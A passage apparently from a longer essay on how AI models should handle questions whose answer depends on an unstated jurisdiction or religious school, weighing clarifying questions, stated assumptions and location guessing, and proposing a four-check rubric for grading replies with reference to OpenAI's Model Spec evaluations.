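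Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Its guidance on honesty allows a model to answer within a framework if the context makes that framework clear. Explaining what a religious teaching means to believers, for instance, doesn't amount to endorsing it. In Raz's terms, such an answer is detached.

But when a Muslim who has mentioned no school asks about the funeral prayer, the context doesn't make the framework clear, so this principle doesn't permit a bare "prescribed". It does allow the model to name a school, cover all four or ask. All three are honest, so the choice depends on the drawbacks of each.

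### Friction, length and caveats nobody reads

The usual objection to clarifying questions is that they annoy people, who came for an answer and now have to type again. That is a real cost, and for a single easy question it often outweighs the benefit. But the user has to name the country only once per conversation. Suppose a tenant asks five questions in a row and each depends on the state. If the model states its assumption every time, and each statement gives the tenant a fresh 70% chance of noticing a mismatch, the expected cost over the whole conversation is about

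0.5 + 5.3 × (1 − p)

Asking once still carries a penalty of 1, so the break-even point rises from 0.76 to about 0.9. A model should therefore ask early when a long conversation is likely. It can also answer and ask in the same message, so the user gets something useful either way. OpenAI recommended this in 2025 where feasible.

A model sometimes has nobody to ask, such as when a program sends it a thousand contracts overnight. Returning a question instead of an answer might also break the software that reads the output. In these settings, the model should state its assumption in every answer, in a form that a person can search for later.

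Length is a problem mainly for answers that cover several frameworks, since stating an assumption such as "in California" adds only two words. An answer that covers four schools' positions on the funeral prayer fits in two sentences because the schools divide into two pairs, but a list of fifty deposit deadlines would make it hard for a tenant to find the one they need. Grouping places with the same rule keeps a list short without leaving anyone out.

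A more serious worry is that people don't read caveats, just as many don't read terms and conditions. *Is That Clear?* shows that people can check less even when they feel well served. If nobody noticed stated assumptions, n would be 0 and stating them would not help. That would be a reason to ask rather than leave assumptions unstated. With n = 0, asking is better than either stating an assumption or leaving it unstated whenever p is below about 0.9. Above that, an unread caveat leaves the user only 0.1 worse off than no caveat.

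How many readers notice a stated assumption also depends on how it is written. A warning that "laws vary, so consult a professional" could follow almost any legal answer, and readers learn to skip it. In "In California, 21 days", readers have to pass the word "California" to reach the answer. Models should also leave the label out when the assumption doesn't change the answer. Starting one answer about the cashier who pockets the takings with "Under German law" does no harm, but readers who see such labels on everything may stop looking at them.

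### Guessing where the user is

A model could avoid both questions and caveats by inferring the user's country from their internet address or from an earlier chat about a flat in Leeds. This would raise p a good deal. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, calls the new guidance on memories and context the most interesting part of OpenAI's revised Model Spec for teams that use ChatGPT's memory.

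The model still needs to say which country its answer is for when p, the chance that it guesses the right one, is higher. IP addresses mislead when people travel or use a VPN, and the user's location may be irrelevant, as when a woman in Berlin asks about her father's flat in Texas. Even if the guess is right 95% of the time, the average penalty is 0.50 if the model leaves its assumption unstated and 0.29 if it states it.

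According to Mowshowitz, the revised Spec tells models to work such information into the answer silently or naturally where possible, without revealing private details. A reply that says "In England" uses the information naturally and lets the user correct it, but one that silently applies English law makes an error harder to find, because the user doesn't know the model guessed.

Some people will object to a model guessing where they are, however politely it words the guess. They may not have realised that the company knew their location, or they may be asking about something they would rather not connect with their home, such as leaving a violent partner. It is better to ask these people, because they can then decline to answer or name a country without giving an address. The model can also say, "If you tell me the state, I can be more precise."

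Models should be more cautious about assuming a user's religion. A user's name, language and country may suggest that they are Hanafi, but many people don't follow the school that is common where they live. The European Union's data protection law also treats religious belief as specially protected information, and a reply that opens with "Since you are Hanafi" could expose someone who shares a screen with family. A model doesn't need any personal information to name the schools and give each one's ruling.

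### Scoring a stated assumption

A grader who sees only that a reply contains a caveat can't tell a useful one from an empty one. Four checks separate them:

- **Present:** The reply names the framework it relies on.
- **Correct:** The conclusion holds under that framework, and the framework fits any clues in the question.
- **Specific:** The name is narrow enough to fix the answer.
- **Visible:** The user meets it in the sentence that gives the conclusion, or just before.

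The table applies them to six replies to the tenant, who has given no clue to the state.

| Reply | Present | Correct | Specific | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "21 days." | No | – | – | – |
| "21 days, but laws vary." | No | – | – | – |
| "In the US, usually 14 to 30 days." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "In New York, 21 days." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "21 days", five paragraphs, then "This assumes California." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
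| "In California, 21 days. Is your flat somewhere else?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each check is worth 1 or 0, multiplying the four marks gives full marks only to the last reply. Averaging them would give the New York reply 75%, although it gives New York landlords a week longer than the law allows. A test builder who wants to see where models go wrong can publish them separately and still use the product as the score.

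How specific a stated assumption must be depends on the question. "In the US" is enough for a question about federal income tax if the reply also gives the year, but it is too broad for one about a deposit. "According to Islamic law" is enough for the number of daily prayers but too broad for the funeral prayer. The answer key should therefore record how specific the assumption must be for each question.

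OpenAI's tests offer a way to run these checks on a large scale. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. Each comes with a brief rubric that covers only the point at issue. A language model reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

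The study averaged fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, so its results are weak evidence about any single rule, and Guo and Wolfe call the picture low-resolution. Their way of checking the rubrics is more useful here. They wrote sample replies, had people label each as compliant or not, and looked into every case where the rubric led to a different verdict. The six replies to the tenant could be used to check a rubric in the same way. That rubric might read, "The reply names the state in the same sentence as the deadline, and the deadline is that state's." If the grader passes "21 days, but laws vary", the builder knows that the rubric or the grader needs fixing.

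The test also needs questions whose answers don't change with the framework, such as the one about the cashier. Without them, a model could earn full marks by starting every reply with "In California" or by asking everyone where they live. On these questions, the builder should deduct a little for a needless label and more for a needless question, in line with their weights of 0.1 and 1.

Visibility is the only check that a rubric can only approximate, because it depends on whether readers notice the label. A researcher could test this by showing 200 tenants from other states the reply "In California, 21 days" and asking each how long their own landlord has. Those who answer "21 days" missed the label. If 70% notice it, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which would put the break-even point between 0.72 and 0.79. Repeating the test with the label at the end of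 the reply would show how much its position matters.
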